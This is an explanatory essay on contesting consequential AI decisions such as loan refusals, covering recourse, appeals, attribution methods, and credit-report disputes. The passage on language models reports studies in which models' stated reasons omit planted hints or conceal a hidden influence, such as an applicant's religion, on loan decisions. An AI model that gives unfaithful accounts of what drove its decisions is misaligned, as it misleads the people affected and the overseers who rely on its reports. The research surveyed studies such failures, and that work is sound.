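# Contestability without explanation as a design goal for consequential AI decisions

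## What does it mean to contest a decision, as opposed to having it explained?

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision about them as wrong, and to get it changed if it is. People use it when they appeal a court ruling or a parking fine. The term entered AI research in the late 2010s, when lenders, employers and public agencies were using software to make more of their decisions about individuals. Much of that software is built with machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Often nobody, including the developers, can then accurately explain why a particular person got a particular answer.

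Much of the research on protecting people affected by AI decisions has tried to provide the explanations they lack. Fewer researchers have asked whether people could do without an explanation if they had some other way to get a wrong decision corrected.

### One refused loan

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a woman named Aisha who wants a mortgage on her first house. The bank's automated system turns her down on the grounds that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio may really be too high, or the figure may be wrong because a clerk made an error, the bank used the wrong formula, or its records are out of date.

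In most systems of this kind, the bank holds facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, debts and length of credit history. A model trained on earlier borrowers turns these features into a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank then picks a threshold and lends to everyone above it. Suppose Aisha scores 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80 (both numbers are from Stewart, 2026, *Beyond Explanation*). Wherever the bank draws the line, some people below it would have repaid, so the bank can be wrong about Aisha even when its software has worked as intended. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) therefore treats the threshold as an ethical choice about how much risk of a wrong decision to accept.

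The bank could offer her any of four things, and people often run them together:

- An explanation, meaning an account of what produced the output. Her debt ratio and short credit history pulled the score down.
- A justification, meaning an argument that the refusal is right under a stated rule. The bank does not lend to anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and hers come to 46%.
- Recourse, meaning a way to get a better decision in future by changing her own circumstances. If she pays off $6,000 and reapplies, she will clear the threshold.
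- An appeal, meaning a formal request that somebody examine this decision again and possibly replace it. She sends in her bank statements and an underwriter reopens the file.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision, and may or may not be faithful.

Even a faithful explanation can fail to justify anything. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, give the case of a lender whose system took an applicant's age into account. That may help the applicant understand the refusal, but it is no valid justification under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to show that the decision follows an acceptable policy, for instance that the loan must end before the borrower retires. The gap runs the other way too. Aisha's bank could show that her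 ratio really does exceed its limit without anybody knowing what the model did with the figure. (Usage varies here: Huang and Grote keep "justification" for something larger, the case for using a model on the whole population of applicants.)

### Looking forward and looking back

Recourse has the more developed technical literature, and it meets a clear need. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, imagine someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal disrupts all of these plans. The person cannot sensibly plan around the refusal without knowing what it would take to get a different decision.

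The usual tool for this is the counterfactual explanation, which states what different inputs would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher. To generate one, an algorithm typically searches for the smallest change to the application that flips the result. The algorithm only needs to submit inputs and see the outputs, so it works even on a model nobody can interpret.

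Venkatasubramanian and Alfano have a small worked example. A university admits applicants on a test score (the SAT) and a school grade average (the GPA), using the rule

0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 ≥ 1.

A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and misses the threshold. Raising either the SAT score to 1500 or the GPA to 3.6 would bring the total to exactly 1. Both counterfactuals are true, and the student can pick whichever looks easier, but neither shows whether the university should have admitted the student with the original scores.

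That last question is the one contestation takes up. Recourse looks forward and takes the decision as sound, whereas contestation looks back at a decision already made and supposes that it may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues put the difference in terms of what would really have happened with the money. A person who follows recourse advice accepts that they would not have repaid, and sets about becoming someone who will. A person who contests holds that they would have repaid all along, and wants the decision to catch up with the facts. (The same paper turns this into formal definitions of a contestable decision.)

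The distinction matters because the wrong remedy can do harm. If the bank's records are out of date, the recourse offer leads Aisha to pay a debt she has already cleared.

Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative and contestation adversarial. In their example, a bank loses little by advising a customer to save more, but may face liability if the customer finds a mistake. Recourse and contestation also call for different counterfactuals. In another of their examples, Kenji would have got a job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. Only the first counterfactual is useful for recourse, since he can gain experience, but the second gives him grounds to contest the decision, because his race should have made no difference. An employer free to choose which to disclose has an obvious reason to disclose the first.

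Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much a challenger must show. A triggering standard requires enough information to start a review, and an overturn standard requires enough to reverse the decision. Their own definition uses the triggering standard, which is lower. The choice matters because Aisha could meet that standard with one bank statement that differs from the bank's figure, and still lose once the underwriter has looked at everything.

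### How contestability became a design goal

In an early case from 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues were designing a machine-learning system to evaluate how therapists delivered psychotherapy. They worried that others would use its output to assess staff crudely, so they let therapists trace a rating back to its sources and record their disagreement with it.

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan extended the idea to professionals in general, and in particular to lawyers who use predictive software in litigation. They thought transparency and explanation were too weak a goal for such tools, because an approach built on explanations pushes questioning out of the system and into appeals and exception handling. They wanted experts to be able to probe and correct the software as they work. This is attractive, but it describes a lawyer who is using the tool directly, while Aisha has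 only a letter. They still recommended explanation software as one part of a contestable system.

The European Union's data protection regulation, in effect from May 2018, included a right to contest some fully automated decisions. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including one that people must have an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm that affects them. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, believe this was the first such framework to make contestability a principle in its own right. They analysed 65 of the public submissions on the proposal. The respondents did not agree on what contestability was, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and expected it to need the same processes as challenges to human decisions.

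Two papers from 2020 moved contestability away from explanation. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) observed that explaining how a system reached a decision does not by itself show whether the system broke any rules. They proposed that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a precise list of constraints on its behaviour. When somebody contests a decision, the organisation checks the record of that decision against the list. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% just after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition regulator investigated and cleared the airline. A contract for such a system might require that cheaper seats sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, and that fares stay within 30% of their average over the previous five years. An investigator could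 check this from records of when each seat sold and at what price, without knowing why the algorithm raised the fares.

The method suits clear-cut rules, as its inventors acknowledge. For a loan, it could establish whether the bank used data it had promised not to use, but hardly whether Aisha would have repaid.

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, tentatively makes the more general proposal that contestability may be an acceptable substitute when nobody can understand a system's inner workings. Walmsley suggests three ways to provide it. A human can make the final decision, weighing the system's output against other evidence. Developers can collect users' judgements of accuracy and fairness during development. Successful challenges can also serve as error signals for the software, as rejected songs do for a music service. Only the first helps a person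 who has already been refused, though the other two may still benefit later applicants by improving the system. Walmsley also admits that human reviewers have their own biases, and that lessons from music recommendations may not apply to criminal sentencing, where the state and the defendant want different things.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American legal tradition of fair procedure. They sorted the possible designs by whether they rely on fixed rules or looser standards, and by whether they stress procedure or substantive rights. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed the design literature and widened the concept to cover human intervention at any stage of a system's life, including its development. Explanation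 is one of five features in their framework, along with safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control, requests for human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. Huang and Grote find this concept too broad because it combines the question of whether to deploy a system at all with the question of whether one person got the right decision. For someone in Aisha's position, the useful sense is the narrower one, which concerns only the individual decision.

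### The dispute

Many writers think contestability requires explanation. The legal scholar Claudio Sarra, as summarised by Alfrink and colleagues, argues that contesting a decision means mounting an articulate defence. Because a defence needs arguments and arguments need information, he concludes that contestability requires explainability. Others derive a right to explanation from the right to contest. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) describes the two as "co-dependent". Even Aler Tubella and colleagues, who want a separate procedure for challenges, hold that people need a good explanation to judge whether a challenge is worth raising.

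Evidence against a decision does not help a person who does not know it is relevant, as the case of Kyle Behm shows. Behm applied for low-skill service jobs, and the employers' screening algorithm used personality tests. A discrimination lawsuit followed, on the ground that the tests were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. Behm has bipolar disorder, and had past job reports indicating that it did not affect his performance. Huang and Grote point out that he might well not have realised that the condition had any bearing on the test or the job.

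Walmsley, by contrast, holds that "one need not know exactly how a decision was made" to challenge it as mistaken or unfair. Dignum and colleagues assume that an applicant can see inside neither the system nor the organisation around it, and still identify several possible objections: the bank has the employment record wrong, it recently lent to others in the same income bracket, or it applied the wrong rule. Another option is a de novo review, in which someone decides the case afresh, without deference to the first decision and without anyone having to prove it wrong. An underwriter who does this for Aisha doesn't need to know how the system arrived at 0.73. *No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) also argues that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

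Stewart argues that a person can have a perfect explanation of a decision and still be unable to contest it, because they may lack evidence, a forum, clear standards for success, or a remedy. This is convincing, but it shows only that explanation is not enough for contestability, and leaves open whether it is necessary.

Some of the disagreement is also about words. The explanation Sarra demands includes a justification of the decision as well as a description of how it was made, and a bank could supply the justification while knowing nothing about the model's inner workings. The substantive disagreement is about who can find errors. Aisha can tell from her own statements if the bank has her debts wrong, but if the debts are right and the model marked her down for something else, she may have no idea where to look.

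## Why might no faithful explanation be available?

Aisha's letter gives one reason for the refusal, that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If she asks how the system arrived at 0.73, she might not get a faithful answer for any of three reasons: the system may be secret, it may be too complex to understand, or the explanation she receives may not match how the system produced that number.

Secrecy can make an explanation unavailable. Companies often treat their models as trade secrets, and lenders worry that applicants would game a published formula. Courts in several American states consult COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. In principle, secrecy is the easiest of the problems to solve, because a legislature or a judge can order disclosure.

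The bank's model is too complex for anyone to explain its decision to Aisha in terms she could use. Suppose the bank gives her everything it has. If the model is a gradient-boosted tree, a common choice for this sort of data, she receives hundreds or thousands of small decision trees whose outputs add up to her score. If it is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, she receives billions of numbers. Either file fully describes the computation, but neither she nor the bank's engineers could find a reason for the decision by reading it.

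An unfaithful explanation gives the person affected by the decision a short, readable account that does not match what happened. The cause is usually complexity, since people who cannot use the full account produce a simpler one. Full disclosure would end the secrecy, but the full account would still be complex, and any summary of it could still be wrong.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

For about a decade, the usual response to complexity has been feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to one decision. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

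LIME starts with Aisha's application and generates many made-up variations on it, such as one with a slightly higher income or a shorter credit history. It runs each one through the bank's model and records the score. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations that most resemble the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. If the debt ratio has a large negative coefficient, LIME reports it as a main reason for the low score. The formula approximates the model only for applications similar to Aisha's, and somebody has to choose how similar they must be.

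SHAP adapts a game theory method that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who earned them jointly. In SHAP, the features are the players. Say the bank's applicants score 0.85 on average. To estimate what the model would predict from only some of Aisha's features, SHAP fills in the rest with values from a reference group of applicants and averages the results. Suppose the estimates are 0.75 with only her debt ratio, 0.80 with only her credit history, and 0.73 with both.

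Adding the debt ratio first lowers the score by 0.10, while adding it after the credit history lowers it by 0.07. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, −0.085. The same calculation for credit history averages −0.05 and −0.02, giving −0.035. Together they make −0.12, which is exactly the gap between Aisha's 0.73 and the average of 0.85. This property is called completeness. If φ stands for a feature's attribution, f(x) for the model's output for this person and E[f(X)] for its average over the reference group, then

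φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

### What follows from an attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that −0.085 next to "debt ratio" does not imply that a lower debt ratio would have raised the score, though readers will assume it does.

The problem is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. Aisha's attribution is therefore −0.12 whether reducing her debts slightly would raise her score, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

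Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. If the model comes from a flexible enough class, such as neural networks, no test based on the attributions alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing between two rival hypotheses about how the model behaves near some person. The hypotheses could be, for example, that the score rises with income and that it falls with income. Yet the paper quotes medical researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for a clinical trial had no effect on survival.

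This is a worst-case result, so attributions could do better on the models banks actually use. But the same paper also reports average-case failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which has the more familiar weakness that an approximation near Aisha's case may be useless for a larger change. It also doesn't cover plain linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. For everything else, the paper recommends running the model many times on altered inputs and examining the outputs.

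Those results are several years old, and newer work has mostly added to the difficulties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information, as income and loan size might. Equally accurate models can rely on either one. No ranking of the features can be faithful to each of these models, stay the same across all of them, and always settle which feature matters more. A proof checker has verified the argument. This result doesn't rule out the ranking Aisha needs, which only has to be faithful to the one model that scored her. But if the bank retrains its model next month, the main reason for her score may change even though nothing about her has.

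*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic failure, in which feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that seemed to predict emotions, because they had not corrected their statistics for the number of tests.

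### When the bank picks the explanation

An engineer debugging a model can try several attribution methods and see which one helps, but a refused applicant gets whichever explanation the bank sends. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference is decisive. Like Huang and Grote, they treat a contested refusal as adversarial, and they point out that a bank expecting a challenge has no incentive to send a revealing explanation.

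The bank doesn't need to lie, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues ran four attribution methods on the same prediction about the same person, in a dataset with twelve features. SHAP gave a large weight to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth. On a standard German credit dataset with twenty features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. They also constructed an example with two groups of applicants, in which changing the reference group from a person's own group to everybody moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

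The bank also has some influence over the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) performed about equally well and gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations for a person could differ even when their predictions matched.

A bank can also manipulate explanations deliberately. LIME and SHAP run made-up applicants through a model, and many of them don't resemble anyone who would apply. The bank can change how its model treats those inputs, and so change the explanations, without altering any real decisions. Researchers had already demonstrated such attacks by the time Bordt and colleagues wrote.

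Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner could check the bank's explanations only by querying the model, and that an examiner who can query it would do better to test its decisions directly and ignore the explanations. Access to the source code and training data would expose outright tampering, but it would not settle which of two reasonable explanation methods gave the correct account.

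This seems right about who should choose, but the further claim that a complicated model has no true reason for its decision goes beyond the evidence. All hundred counterfactuals for a German applicant are true of the model, and the problem is that the bank decides which one to disclose. A regulator could reduce that discretion by fixing the method, its settings and the reference group in advance. The bank would still choose the model, and the regulator would impose one convention among several, but an applicant could at least compare her explanation with other people's.

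### Language models that explain themselves

An organisation can now give an application to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. Many of these models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. These written reasons could explain the decision despite the model's complexity, provided that they match what produced it.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer switches to B, the hint evidently caused the change, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

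Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, so the low figures from 2025 are not inherent to the technology. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information, though final answers are also short and leave out most things. The lower figure is the relevant one for an applicant, because she would probably see only the final answer.

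Researchers disagree about how far to trust these percentages. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that mentioning the hint in a final check doesn't prove it had any influence. Young also found that three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also come from exam questions with planted hints, so they may not apply to decisions such as loan applications.

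Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied a situation much closer to Aisha's. They had seven language models decide on loans, job interviews and university places. For each application they generated two versions that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing, and compared the decisions. They reported a hidden influence if the difference shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

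Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor. The stated reason for the rejection was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, while the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Formal writing raised approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two of Google's Gemma models, again without appearing in the stated reasons.

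The effects are small, and the method measures a net shift over thousands of cases, so it cannot show that religion decided any particular one. Some rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended way, although a quality check discarded 42% of the candidate factors. Even so, Aisha's letter could have come from such a system. "Your debt ratio is too high" would be a plausible reason, but another applicant with the same ratio could still have got the loan.

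There is also good evidence that self-explanations carry real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from health and business data. An observer, itself a language model, saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

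gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer is right 80% of the time unaided and 84% with the explanation, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. The measured gains ran from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations were useful but corrected only about a third of the observers' mistakes. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In an income-prediction task, changes in education and occupation made such explanations more likely, but changes in sex and race did not. This suggests that the models were failing to describe complicated judgements more than hiding prejudice.

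Applicants often want to know, more specifically, what would have changed the answer, and here the results are worse. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used tables small enough to run seven models on every possible combination of features, which showed exactly where each model's answer flipped. When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed more than necessary. Asked what would push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. Such an answer would help Aisha as little as hearing that the bank would have approved a millionaire. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to propose changes too small to work. On income predictions, the share of counterfactuals that flipped the answer fell from 97% to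 36%.

Larger models seem to explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the counterfactuals they wrote more often changed their decisions. It also found that prompting a model with a rationale produced smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement but were less faithful. An operator could therefore make its explanations more convincing but less accurate, perhaps without realising it.

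Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special access to its own workings. In experiments by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models on experimental results about themselves and each other, and each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. These findings may be compatible, since the first concerns free-form explanations by leading models and the second concerns yes-or-no predictions by small models after training. If the second result holds more widely, an outside expert who has tested a system could explain it as well as the system can.

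### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, to avoid relying on what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to translate activations into English and a second to reconstruct the activations from the English. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain some information about the activations. The descriptions include traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, which would interest somebody who suspects discrimination. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithfulness, and a model may represent a person's gender without using it in the decision.

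Karvonen and colleagues tested this tool and two others on ordinary behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. For many such experiments, they asked a strong model to predict the outcomes, with or without the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The activation translator's descriptions explicitly said that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Editing the input and running the model again established the cause for one or two dollars per investigation. The tools have done better at uncovering behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and better ones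 may be developed.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both lowered their ambitions for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks to safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, the written reasoning of future systems will show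 less of how they reached their answers.

### The case for interpretable models

All of this assumes that the organisation needs an opaque model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions it usually doesn't. A simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model it could replace it. Rudin concluded that organisations should use models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points-based scorecards. On this view, the organisation is responsible for the missing explanation because it chose the model, and designing appeals around that gap excuses the choice too easily.

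The argument is strong for tabular credit data. Lenders used scorecards for decades before machine learning arrived. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models of home-equity loans. Rudin's group submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. Rudin also points to a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS. On the medical datasets in Bordt and colleagues' paper, linear regression likewise performed about as well as a random forest.

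Simple models do sometimes give up a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy, which may matter to a bank with millions of customers. An interpretable formula can also have an opaque input. If Aisha's bank adds up five numbers and one of them is a score it bought from another company, she can read the formula and still not know why she failed.

Free text is harder, because a model that adds up points for individual words is easy to read but will badly misjudge a letter explaining why somebody missed three payments. As a compromise, a language model could extract specific facts from the letter, such as the dates of a hospital stay, and a readable formula could make the decision. Nobody could fully explain the extraction, but the applicant could check the facts. This works less well when the formula's input is a judgement, such as whether the letter is credible, because the formality of the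 writing might still influence that judgement.

The inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and no pixel means anything by itself. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, and these were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at identifying bird species. If an insurer rejected a patient's claim based on a scan, such a system could tell her which earlier scan hers resembled. But nobody can read how the network computes the resemblance, so she would not learn in what respect the scans were alike.

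Bordt and colleagues expected most of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties' interests conflict. A scorecard's designer could still choose among many equally accurate scorecards. Rudin suggested that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Under such a rule, Aisha's bank would have to quantify what it gains by using a model it cannot explain to her.

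## Can a person show that a decision is wrong without knowing why it was made?

Suppose Aisha never finds out how the bank's model produced 0.73. She could still try to show that the refusal was wrong, but whether she could succeed depends on what counts as wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define two kinds of wrong decision, both judged by the bank's own standards.

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If Aisha would have repaid, the refusal is normatively contestable. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the bank settles for lending to people whose features give them a better than 80% chance of repaying. If the true chance for someone with Aisha's features is above 80% and the bank refused her anyway, the refusal is epistemically contestable. In symbols, let x be her true features, x̃ the features in the bank's file, p(x) the true probability that someone with features x repays,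 p̂ the model's estimate of that probability, and τ the threshold. Then

- the bank refuses her if p̂(x̃) ≤ τ;
- the refusal is epistemically contestable if p(x) > τ;
- the refusal is normatively contestable if she would have repaid.

An epistemic error can therefore come from a bad model, bad data, or both. The two standards can also give different results. If 85% of people with Aisha's features repay, the bank should have approved her under its own rule, even if she would not have repaid.

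These definitions hold the bank to aims it already accepts, which is useful because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. They exclude objections to the aims themselves, such as that 80% is too strict or that the bank should not use a certain feature at all.

### Why explanations only locate an error nearby

One might hope that an explanation would expose a bad decision by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the German credit dataset, in which a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. Wanting to borrow more should not make anyone a better risk, so at least one of these decisions must be wrong. But the applicant cannot tell which. The bank could accept the whole argument and reply that it should have refused both loans. (The tree was a deliberately poor one. It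 was right in 68% of test cases, and approving everybody would have been right in about 70%.)

They prove that this sort of conflict guarantees an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but they also construct cases in which the applicant's own decision is correct. For example, suppose a single feature x runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of repayment is x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x up to the midpoint and 2 − 2x after it, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.20 and approves a person at 0.26. Treating such similar people so differently seems wrong, but both should have been refused, so the mistake is the approval at 0.26 and not the refusal at 0.20.

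Two other kinds of explanation also fail in the same toy model. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case. For a person at 0.60, it would accurately report that a higher x lowers the score. The model has this backwards, since a higher x makes repayment more likely, yet it correctly approves everyone between 0.50 and 0.70. Someone who disputes what LIME reports may therefore have found only a wrong score, not a wrong decision. The Anchors method finds a short rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer, such as "approve anyone between 0.25 and 0.75". A banker who knows that people below 0.50 are bad risks will see that the rule is faulty, but the approval of someone at 0.55 is still correct.

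All of this depends on common sense being right, which it sometimes isn't. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old applicant and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

These results concern proof, which Aisha may not need to get her file reopened. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a nearby error a very weak signal because most models have errors somewhere. That seems too dismissive of a case like the German one. If asking for slightly more money would have turned a refusal into an approval, an underwriter should at least look at the application.

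### Wrong data

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. Wrong data is the most straightforward. If Aisha can prove that the data on file about her is wrong, and the model would approve her on the corrected file, the refusal is epistemically contestable.

The theorem assumes that a model nobody understands is correct, but the proof needs it to be correct only for Aisha's corrected features. The bank would lend to the next applicant with those features, so it would be hard for the bank to deny that they merit a loan. Aisha need not trust the model herself, because she is only asking the bank to apply it consistently.

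Aisha does need to see what the bank has on file, and somebody has to run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues would give her what-if access, which would let her submit altered inputs and see the results. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler process in which the bank shows applicants their records, asks whether they are right, and reruns the application if they are not. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only by luck. Aisha will know something is wrong if the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a debt ratio below 40% and she can work out that hers is 38%, but not if it tells her that it would have approved her with a longer credit history.

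### Disputing a credit report

Americans have had a right to challenge data in this way since 1970. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on people's borrowing, and lenders use scores computed from those files. Anyone who finds an error can dispute it with the bureau, which must investigate, generally within 30 days. The consumer doesn't need to know anything about the scoring formula. Lenders' machine-learning models can draw on the same files, so the evidence on errors should apply to them fairly well.

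*What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), by the American consumer advocacy group NCLC, lists typical errors in credit reports: debts run up by identity thieves, information about other people with similar names, and living people marked as dead. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to study how common errors are. Participants checked their reports and disputed whatever looked wrong. The FTC sent the disputed reports to the scoring company FICO for rescoring, then compared the old reports with the new ones.

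In the results, released in 2012, about 26% of participants found at least one potentially material error, according to *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021). The FTC later reported that one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. About one in twenty moved into a better credit tier, which would probably have got them a cheaper car loan. So most people who found an error got something corrected, but only about a fifth of those who found one gained enough to change how a lender would treat them. A person can be right about the data and still have no case against the decision. Later surveys by the magazine Consumer Reports found similar percentages, according to NCLC. Sandler notes, however, that one of those surveys did not use a representative sample and that an industry-funded study found lower error rates.

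Outside a study, people have to notice the error for themselves. Sandler, writing for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus, examined a sample of about five million credit records. Dispute flags appeared on 2.1% of general credit cards opened between 2012 and 2019, and on less than 1% of car loans, student loans and store cards. The flagged accounts had been on file for an average of more than two years before the flag appeared. Scores then rose by 3 to 13 points on average, depending on the type of credit. Flags were more than three times as common on car loans in majority-Black neighbourhoods as in majority-White ones, which could reflect more errors, more refusals that prompt people to check, or both. The data exclude disputes that the bureaus settled quickly, so they probably omit many disputes that succeeded easily.

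The process can also fail people with excellent evidence. ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation, reported on Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit score fell by roughly 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Sheppard sent documents, and the loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she was not responsible. The three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. When she tried again by certified mail, TransUnion sent a postcard saying it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued in January 2026.

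In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers handling disputes over 38 million items, or nearly 900 items per worker per working day. The company says it has since added staff.

People who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes how the company says it responded. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of these complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, after the Trump administration cut back the agency. TransUnion's rate roughly halved. Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding consent order with the CFPB, showed no similar drop.

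These rates are hard to interpret because the complaints have changed. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the previous year's number, and about 5.8 million concerned credit reporting, according to a note by the law firm Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Many come from companies that charge customers to dispute accurate information, and the CFPB says the data do not reliably show what consumers experience. Still, an influx of bad complaints would not easily explain why Equifax's rate held up. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also describes bureaus sending near-identical replies to more than a thousand people at a time, which seems inconsistent with individual investigation.

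Sheppard's difficulty was that she had nobody who would read her proof. It had nothing to do with opacity, since she knew which entry was wrong and could prove it.

### Evidence the model never considered

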